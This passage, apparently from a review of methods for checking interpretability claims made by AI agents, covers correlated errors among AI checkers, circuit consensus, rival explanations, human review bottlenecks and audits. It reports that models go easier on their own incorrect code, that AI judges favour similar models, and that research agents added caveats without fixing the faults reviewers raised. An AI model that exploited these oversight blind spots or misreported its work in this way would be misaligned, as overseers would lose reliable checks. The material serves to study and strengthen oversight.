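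Using a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of those from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55% of those from different systems. Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs that voted. But some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because two programs that fail on the same input outvote the third.

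#### Reviewing familiar work

AI models are also more lenient when they review their own work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models correct and incorrect code without naming its author, and let them write and run tests. Three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own incorrect code but 37–52% of the other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own incorrect code and 75% of the others'.

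A different reviewer would not have solved the problem. The GPT models also rejected much more of the other models' correct code, so they were harsher towards unfamiliar work without being much better at judging it. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the incorrect version and accepted the correct one in only 19% of matched pairs. Checking a mechanistic claim may be easier, because the reviewer can compare their own result with a reported one, which these reviewers could not do.

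The evidence from other tasks is more favourable to mixing models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Checking improved results most when the checker came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

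In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. The study is a preprint by a single author.

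#### How independent different models are

Models from different companies can still share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, and showed that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. As models improve, adding another one may therefore give a project less independence.

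Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much this overlap reduces the information provided by a panel of ten AI judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify which mistakes they share.

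A project could test its checkers by planting errors in submissions that have already passed careful checks. It might shift a token position by one, restrict a metric to the first 20 examples or delete a script. Suppose two models check these submissions and each misses 20 of 100 planted errors. If their mistakes were independent, the second model would catch about 16 of the 20 that the first one missed. If it catches only five, the project should look for a different second checker.

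## Combining claims and settling conflicts between them

A shared record can mislead people even if every claim in it has survived replication. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true, with independent errors. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To be 95% sure of the whole set, a project would need each claim to be 99.7% likely to be true. On average only one of the 20 is false, so the record is still useful for looking up a single head, but it is much less reliable for a complete account of a behaviour, which one false claim can invalidate.

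Claims that are each true can also lead to a false conclusion when combined. In the earlier example with heads P, Q and R, Q and R can each compensate for the loss of the other. One contributor removes Q, another removes R, and each finds no change and correctly reports that the model can do without that head. A reader who combined the reports would expect the model to do without both, but removing both lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1.

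In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for IOI in GPT-2. They removed three connections from the otherwise intact model, separately and together.

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing two of these connections lowers accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, so the model usually prefers the wrong one. This is surprising because the connections form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output, and cutting one link of a chain should do about as much harm as cutting two. The result needs independent replication, but if it holds, a project that tested only single removals would record all three connections as unnecessary.

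No project can test every combination of claims, since 20 claims form 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. A project can instead test the merged explanation as a whole, as causal scrubbing does, and then test pairs of claims about the same step.

### Matching components and behaviours

Before testing a combination of claims, someone has to work out which ones concern the same thing. Contributors may list heads, connections between heads, or whole paths from input to output. Arad and colleagues report that one entry to the 2025 shared task scored whole paths. Converting one kind of list into another can change the claim. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the same circuits in two ways, keeping either the selected connections alone or every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. The second method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A merged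 record that reduced every circuit to a list of components could therefore make a poor circuit look good.

Two claims can name the same component but describe different behaviours. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, in five models, circuits made of whole components overlapped substantially across unrelated tasks because they contained mostly the same MLP layers. Ablating one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit did. A shared MLP layer is therefore weak evidence that two claims are related. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next, so a difference in neurons is weak evidence that two claims conflict.

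A better test is to run each circuit on the other's prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their copying circuits. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, they again found circuits that differed in their connections but generally worked on one another's prompts. A project could record such circuits as variants of one claim.

### Swapping weights between heads

Contributors may also give different names to heads that do the same job. Haklay and colleagues propose a comparison that doesn't depend on the names. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads in a circuit, they exchanged the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ), and separately the weights that determine what they write (OV). The distance between the heads is

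distance = ½ × (change after the KQ swap + change after the OV swap)

Each change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's predictions before and after the swap, which is 0 if the predictions are identical. The researchers used 40 prompts per task.

They then used the silhouette score to check whether heads in the same group were closer to one another than to heads in other groups. If a head's average distance is a to its own group and b to the nearest other group, its score is (b − a) / max(a, b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.67. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

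| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (average) | Correlation with published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The last column shows how well the silhouette score predicted which groupings would match the published ones. Published groups scored higher than random groups on every task, so the measure detects something about function. But even the best score, 0.21, is low, and the correlation for Pythia-160M is close to zero.

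The distance between two heads can also be small because both contribute little, whatever they do, or because backup heads compensate for the swap. Conversely, two heads in different layers might do the same job but fail the test because each is adapted to the residual stream in its own layer. Haklay and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept. A project could use it to find labels that might be duplicates, then run experiments to compare the heads they describe.

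### Union, intersection and consensus

When several runs or contributors produce circuits for the same behaviour, the simplest ways to combine them are to keep everything that appears in any of the circuits (the union) or only what appears in all of them (the intersection). A project can also keep whatever appears in at least a fixed share of the circuits.

Redundancy can make the stricter rules drop too many components. Suppose half of the runs find P and Q, and the other half find P and R. Their intersection is P alone, which scores 1 when the model scores 4. A rule that keeps components found in at least 60% of runs gives the same result, because Q and R each appear in only half. The union is correct here, but it can fail in other cases. If three components add 3, 3 and −3, the model scores 3, and either positive component alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, but the union of those two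 circuits scores 6.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the scores that different methods gave to each edge by taking the maximum (similar to a union), the minimum (similar to an intersection) or the average, which worked best. But on the benchmark's private test set, averaging three fast gradient methods gave the same mean CPR as the best single method (1.59, where higher is better) and a slightly worse CMD. Adding a slower method raised CPR to 1.83. That method scored 1.75 alone, so about two thirds of the gain came from using a better method rather than from combining methods.

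#### Consensus over attribution graphs

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, applied a strict agreement rule to attribution graphs, which show how learned features contributed to one output. Researchers usually prune these graphs with two thresholds, one for features and one for the edges between them, and different thresholds leave different circuits. Parekh built one graph per prompt, pruned it under several pairs of thresholds, and scored each edge's stability by the share of settings in which it survived. Edges that survived every setting formed the core. Of the others, those that survived at least half were "contingent", and the rest were "noise".

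The settings must not be nested. If every looser setting keeps all the edges that the strictest one keeps, the consensus is the strictest setting's circuit. Parekh therefore crossed the thresholds, so that some settings kept few features but many edges and others kept many features but few edges. With nine crossed settings, the consensus differed from each of the nine individual circuits on 42 of 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and on all 20 for Llama-3.2-1B.

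Parekh measured the influence a smaller circuit retains by adding up the absolute weights of its edges and dividing by the total for the full graph. Across the nine crossed settings, the consensus retained 81% of the influence for Gemma and 89% for Llama. A separate experiment added edges back to a core to show the trade-off in retaining more.

| Circuit | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
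| Core | 625 | 78% |
| Core plus a compact set of added edges | 9,546 | 91% |
| Larger circuit after further pruning | 18,690 | 94% |
| Core plus all added edges | 36,350 | 96% |

The first 13 points require about 9,000 extra edges, and the next five require nearly 27,000. This core came from three nested settings, so the figures illustrate how many extra edges each gain requires better than they illustrate the value of agreement. Parekh reports that the contingent edges carry 45% of total influence, but that can't be a share of the same total if the core carries 78%.

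The evidence that consensus picks out the important edges is mixed. On Gemma, the consensus retained more influence than the same number of random edges from the union on only 37 of 50 prompts. An intervention on 20 prompts gave a clearer result. Copying the activations of consensus features from a prompt with a different answer moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as copying all the features in the union did. Copying the same number of random features moved it 20% as far.

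#### Bootstrapping edge scores

Parekh varied the thresholds on a fixed prompt, while Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, they drew ten resamples of the training prompts and calculated each edge's EAP-IG score on each one. For IOI in GPT-2, 9.1% of edges helped performance on some resamples and harmed it on others. They kept an edge only if a 95% confidence interval around its average score lay entirely on one side of a threshold.

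On validation data, this filter improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task but worsened CMD in four. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28, where 0 is best. Keeping the consistent edges produced circuits that performed the task well but often matched the model less closely.

The filter is also less strict than a true 95% interval would make it. Nikankin and colleagues divided the standard deviation across resamples by the square root of the number of resamples. In a bootstrap, that standard deviation already estimates the sampling error, so the division makes the interval about 3.2 times too narrow. An edge with an average score of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.05 gets an interval of 0.04 ± 0.03 and passes a threshold of zero. The usual interval, 0.04 ± 0.10, includes zero, so the edge would fail.

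#### Why agreement between runs is not enough

Runs of one method can agree because they share a mistake. All of Parekh's settings prune the same graph, so if the transcoder used to build it has split one mechanism into several features, every pruned circuit will contain that split.

How much the circuits agree also depends on the method. ACDC is deterministic, so getting the same circuit from identical runs is not evidence about the model. When Chen and colleagues changed only the arbitrary order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer, 174 of the 608 edges found in at least one run appeared in all of them. Another method, edge pruning, produced much more similar circuits when its objective was to match all of the model's predictions than when it was to get the right answer. For IOI, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.34 with the first objective and 0.06 with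 the second, although average accuracy was at least 97% with both.

Stability is still useful for deciding which edges to test first, but it doesn't prove that an edge is correct. Unstable edges can also be real parts of the mechanism, like Q or R.

### When incompatible explanations pass the same tests

Some conflicts remain after every contributor has run the agreed tests correctly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

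A network can compute XOR of two inputs, A and B, from simpler operations in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Or it could check for "A without B" and "B without A", and output "true" if either check succeeds. An explanation has to state which operations the network uses and where it performs them.

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, they could assign logical operations to each subnetwork's neurons in about 536 ways that were consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started with two algorithms and searched for where the network might implement each one. Both algorithms had placements with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, 159 in total.

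As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first approach, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on more logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

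The totals may exaggerate the disagreement, since some circuits could differ only in neurons that add nothing. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

#### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues searched a language model for IOI circuits while penalising overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name on every test sentence when the researchers set all other edges to zero. The overlap is about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random circuits of these sizes would share, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

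Twenty such searches shared only 11 edges, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against a common core. But those 11 edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly share no edges, so IOI as a whole does seem to have a small core. But when the researchers separated the sentences by which name came first, they could find good circuits without the three edges that had seemed most important.

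Those three connections alone also form a circuit with 86.7% accuracy, which runs through head 10.7, one of the Negative Name Movers. Without the inputs that normally direct its attention, the head probably attends equally to every word. It would then lower the logit of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary". That gives the right answer, but not necessarily in the way the intact model does. Chen and colleagues argue that their rival circuits are active during normal operation. Success with everything else set to zero is weak evidence for this claim, because the zeroing can create a computation that the model doesn't otherwise perform.

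### Separating the rivals or recording them all

When a project receives two incompatible explanations, it can look for an intervention for which they predict different results. Suppose one contributor says a neuron in an XOR network records "A and B", and another says it records "A without B". The project can copy the neuron's activation from a run where both inputs are true into a run where only B is true. The first explanation predicts that the network will then answer "false", and the second predicts "true". Copying the same activation into a run where only A is true would not distinguish them, because both explanations predict that the answer will change to "false".

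*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls an interpretability task identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. New kinds of intervention can rule out rival explanations. Removing interventions can't make a perfect explanation unique, because any rival that was also perfect on the full set is still perfect on the smaller one.

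Sometimes no available intervention can distinguish between the competing explanations. The paper's minimal example has two equally simple explanations that are mirror images, so preferring the simpler one doesn't settle the choice. In such cases, the paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations instead of picking one arbitrarily.

A list of 45,543 explanations would be useless to most readers, but a project can often summarise the set. For the redundant heads, "P and Q" and "P and R" become "P and at least one of Q and R". For larger sets, the record could list what the surviving explanations share, where they differ, and which interventions contributors have already tried. A later contributor with a new kind of test would then know where to use it.

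Whether a project needs to choose between rival explanations depends partly on what people want from an explanation. On the realist view, a network carries out one algorithm, and researchers should try to find it. Realists can't accept either of two rivals until evidence rules out the other. On the pragmatic view, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours, explanations are tools for prediction and control, so both rivals can stay in use. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions.

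The pragmatic view is reasonable when the rival claims imply the same answer to every question that users will ask. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers can use either "P and Q" or "P and R". But someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both Q and R, so a practical goal can require a record as complete as a realist would want.

### What meta-analysis would need

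Meta-analysis combines measurements from several studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose one contributor finds that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 20%, with a standard error of 2 points, and another finds 26%, with a standard error of 4. Weighting each result by 1 divided by its squared standard error gives 21.2%, with a standard error of about 1.8.

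This works only if both contributors measured the same quantity. If a third contributor lets the backup heads respond and finds a fall of 3%, the average of all three results would describe neither experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that interpretability would need standard measures of effect size, preregistered analyses and open sharing of activations. A meta-analysis would also have to account for differences in the questions, types of explanation and experimental conditions. The registry described earlier would supply the null results, uncertainties and prompt lists this requires.

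For a single public model, re-running one agreed experiment on everyone's prompts may be easier than averaging their separate results. Meta-analysis would be more useful for finding out whether a mechanism recurs across models, because testing more prompts on one model doesn't show whether the mechanism exists in others.

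## What still needs human review, and whether it limits the pace

The tests for mechanistic claims all require people to make some decisions, such as whether a backup head belongs in a circuit or which of two rival explanations to keep. How much this slows a project depends on how the project organises review. Review can take a lot of work without causing delays, because many reviewers can work at the same time. It becomes a bottleneck when a few trusted people must judge everything, or when reviewers can't judge a claim until the one before it has been decided.

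### How far one reviewer can hold up a project

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit. If N workers can divide a share p of the work among themselves but not the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a contributor takes 20 hours to produce a claim and one shared reviewer takes 2.2 hours to check it. The 20-hour figure is invented, but 2.2 hours is the average time experts needed in the MechEvalAgent study. If contributors can divide production perfectly and every claim goes through the same reviewer, p is 20/22.2, or 0.90.

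| Contributors | Hours per claim | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| No limit | 2.2 | 10.1 |

With one reviewer, the project can go at most about ten times as fast as one contributor and one reviewer taking turns, however many contributors join. If the reviewer checks finished claims while contributors work on new ones, nine contributors are enough to get close to this limit, because they fill nearly all of the reviewer's time.

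Review limits the pace more as agents get faster. If agents cut production time to two hours, review takes more than half of the total time, and extra contributors can make the project at most 1.9 times as fast.

A second reviewer doubles the ceiling, and ten reviewers raise it to about a hundred. But more reviewers don't help as much when claims depend on one another. If ten claims each build on the one before, and each waits a week for a decision, the waiting alone adds ten weeks. Contributors could carry on without a decision, but if 10% of claims fail review, the chance that the first nine all pass is only 39%, so contributors would often have to redo later work.

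### What machines can check

Expert review times varied widely around the 2.2-hour average. In the study by Bai and colleagues, experts took 1.0 hour to check an agent's replication of published work, 2.3 hours for an open-ended project and 3.35 hours for a human-written repository. MechEvalAgent typically took less than 30 minutes for the agents' work and about an hour for the human repositories. Several copies can run at once, so its checks needn't wait for one another.

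If software did the mechanical checks and a person needed only 30 minutes for the rest, the ceiling would rise from about ten to about forty. But nobody seems to have measured this saving. The experts in the study filled in the whole checklist themselves, without starting from MechEvalAgent's report.

According to Bai and colleagues, the 20 problems that only the experts found were matters of interpretation and scope. But software could probably have caught the misreported neuron effect mentioned earlier by tracing the number back to the code that produced it. Some of the work that now needs human reviewers is therefore likely to move to software.

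Software can judge what a description means more easily when it has a reference answer. Khan and colleagues measured agreement between their language-model judges and people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 between the models and the human raters, not far below the 0.83 between two human raters. A new claim about a language model has no reference answer, so a person has to judge whether "copies names" is a fair description of what the experiments found.

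| Question | What software can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run, and do the numbers recur? | Most of the checking | Settling ambiguous cases |
| Does an intervention have the predicted effect? | Run it and score the result | Deciding whether it tests the claim |
| Meaning: does the label fit the component? | Compare it with a reference answer | Judging labels that have no reference |
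| Scope: does the conclusion go beyond the tests? | Compare the stated inputs with those in the code | Deciding how far a result should generalise |
| Importance: is the claim worth building on? | List possible weaknesses | Ranking them |

A project could also have people look more closely at items on which MechEvalAgent's three runs disagree, as Bai and colleagues suggest. For most checklist items, all three runs agreed on more than 90% of the outputs, so people would have fairly few disagreements to review.

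Laboratories have published little about how they review agents' interpretability work. Goodfire released Scribe, a tool that lets agents run code in notebooks and records the code and its output. Bai and colleagues used it in their study. A reviewer can read these notebooks to see which experiments failed before the agent wrote its report. Khan and colleagues also mention a 2025 account in which Bissell and colleagues describe workflow lessons from open-ended interpretability experiments with agents. There seems to be no public count of the hours laboratories spend on this review or of the results their reviewers discard.

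### When agents run a whole project

The best recent evidence on judging importance comes from AI research more broadly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished conference papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for running experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

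One question was about the personas language models adopt. The other, closer to interpretability, was how to detect that the character of a tabular model's input data had changed. The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

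The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few of the network's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Re-running the agent's code would not have revealed the mistake, because the experiments could all be correct and still not support such a broad conclusion.

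AI reviewers raised many of the human experts' later objections while the agents were still working. The agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. But the AI reviews listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight. The human experts helped mainly by identifying which faults mattered most.

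These AI reviews could have screened out both papers before they reached the experts, saving what Kirgis and colleagues say is days of grading. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject nearly everything. If they reject nearly everything, using them as a screen would save time but lose good results.

The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. However, a second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software failed in similar ways. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them. Producing a single mechanistic claim is a much narrower task than writing a conference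 paper, so the result applies more to agents that choose what to investigate than to agents that explain a given head.

### A project with mechanical checking

A collaboration can grow faster when software can verify contributions. In mathematics, *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 50 contributors settled 22,028,942 questions between September 2024 and April 2025.

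The questions concern an operation, written ⋄, that combines any two elements of a set into one. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. The project listed 4,694 simple laws and asked, for every ordered pair, whether the first law implies the second. For example, x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x does not imply x ⋄ (y ⋄ z) = (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z. If x ⋄ y is the average of x and y, the first law holds, but the second fails because 0 ⋄ (0 ⋄ 4) is 1 while (0 ⋄ 0) ⋄ 4 is 2. A counterexample like this is easy to check, even though it can be hard to find.

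Earlier online collaborations in mathematics relied on human moderators to review contributions and fit them together. A moderator spending one minute on each of the 22 million questions would have needed about 180 working years. Contributors instead wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step. They proved about 600,000 results directly, and other software derived the rest from these. Because an incorrect proof would not pass the check, the serious errors in many of the informal proofs did little harm, and nobody had to know or trust the person or program that had supplied a proof.

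Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant, so maintainers checked the definitions and theorem statements. They also checked the scripts that ran outside Lean and banned some proof methods that relied on less trusted software. Bolan and colleagues report that having too few maintainers at the start hampered review and led to design choices that were hard to undo.

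This human work didn't grow in proportion to the number of results, because one definition of a law's meaning applied to millions of questions. Mechanistic claims usually lack such a shared definition. A claim about head 9.9, for example, has its own behaviour, input distribution, intervention and metric, and a reviewer has to check that these fit together. MIB, which has common settings, is probably the nearest equivalent in interpretability, but it scores circuits and doesn't assess what their parts do.

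The mathematical project was also unusually easy to divide. Contributors could each work on a few implications without understanding anyone else's method, and software assigned tasks so that two people didn't claim the same one. The results also combined by simple rules. For example, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. No such rule applies to claims about two attention heads that can each compensate for the loss of the other.

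### Compact proofs of what a network does

Researchers have tried to bring this kind of certainty to interpretability. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The models use a simple mechanism in which the head attends more strongly to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the one just below it, and copies what it attends to.

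The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, without using the mechanism. An explanation of the mechanism allows a shorter proof. Using the structure of the network, the researchers showed that the model must be right on a given input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, so they needed to check only those. Still shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of each number. The proof assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

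| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

These proofs are attractive for a project with many contributors because a bad explanation leads to a weak guarantee or a long proof, not a false guarantee. The project would have to score both the guarantee and the proof's length, because checking every input gives the best guarantee without any explanation. More faithful explanations also led to better guarantees. One group of proofs replaced the attention calculation with a simple approximation, and for proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for models that the approximation fitted more closely.

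The last two rows show why a low guarantee is hard to interpret. Combining worst cases more carefully doubled the accuracy bound, so a low bound can come from a loose proof as well as from a poor explanation.

#### Why the method does not yet scale

Checking every input to a language model is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ prompts of only four tokens. A proof therefore has to rely heavily on the explanation, which is difficult with this method.

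No explanation is exact, and the proof has to assume that the remaining errors combine in the worst possible way. Suppose each layer could at worst double an error that in practice stays about the same size. After 30 layers, the proof would have to allow for an error about a billion times larger than the real one, making the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their one-layer models. When they approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Researchers could estimate what typically happens instead of proving a worst-case bound, but then the guarantee would no longer be certain.

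Later work has extended the idea without removing this obstacle. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess any causal explanation of a network, however researchers found it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to find circuits that provably agree with the full model across a continuous region of inputs, or when activations outside the circuit vary within set limits. Its experiments used vision models. Such a guarantee is much stronger evidence than a score on sampled inputs, but it doesn't establish what the circuit computes. Contributors can't yet rely on either kind of proof to explain a large language model.

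### Random audits

A project that can't prove its claims can still estimate how many are wrong by having reviewers thoroughly check a random sample of the accepted ones. If a share p of the claims is false, the chance of finding no false claims in a sample of 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 4.9%, so finding no errors in 60 claims gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%.

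At 2.2 hours per claim, auditing a sample of 60 claims takes 132 hours, whether the record holds 1,000 claims or 100,000. Reviewing 10,000 claims individually would take 22,000 hours. Lowering the upper bound on the error rate to 1% requires a larger sample, of 299 claims with no errors. If the reviewers find two errors among the 60, the upper bound rises to about 10%.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every false claim they see. If the 51 extra problems that MechEvalAgent reported were all real, the experts in that study caught 63% of the total (87 of 138). Reviewers who caught 63% of false claims could find no errors in 60 claims even if the true error rate were 7.7%. Planting errors, as suggested earlier for testing automated checkers, would also show how much human reviewers miss.

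An average can also hide a bad contributor. Someone who supplied 2% of the claims would have only about one in a sample of 60, so the audit could miss them even if all their work was wrong. Auditing a minimum number of claims from each contributor, or from each AI model that contributors use, would help. The project should also choose the sample after the claims are submitted, so contributors don't know which ones to prepare more carefully.

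Audits can allow claims to enter the record provisionally before anyone has read them, so less of the work has to wait for review. But audits measure the quality of the record as a whole, not whether a particular claim is true, so claims that many others rely on still need individual review.

### Whether human review is the limiting step

Human review probably limits progress when the work is open-ended. Agents can produce experiments much faster than experts can decide whether they answer a worthwhile question, and the papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied took experts days to grade. People also have to invent new tests when old ones fail. For example, someone had to notice that an alignment map could find a carry variable that the model doesn't seem to use. More reviewers would help only if they had the right expertise, and people with that expertise would often otherwise be doing the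 research.

But things other than a shortage of reviewers can hold a project back. Both of the agents' papers would have failed even with unlimited reviewers, because the research was poor. Better agents or tools could fix problems like the incomplete tests and broken code in the study by Khan and colleagues before a reviewer sees the work. And if a test accepts false explanations, hiring more people to run it won't make the record more reliable.

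Human review is less likely to limit the pace for narrow claims with fixed prompts, interventions and predictions. Software can run the tests, while people audit a sample and concentrate on the claims that others use most. REMIX relied on staff to direct newcomers' work, but a project with a good claim record and a shared test would need less supervision per claim. Its experts would still have to design the record and the test, and mistakes at that stage could be hard to undo, as in the Equational Theories Project.

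A project could find out what limits its pace by recording when contributors submit each claim, when a reviewer opens it and when the reviewer decides. If claims wait three weeks for a review that takes two hours, the project needs more reviewers or fewer compulsory reviews. It needs better claims if reviewers are idle or reject most of what they read.
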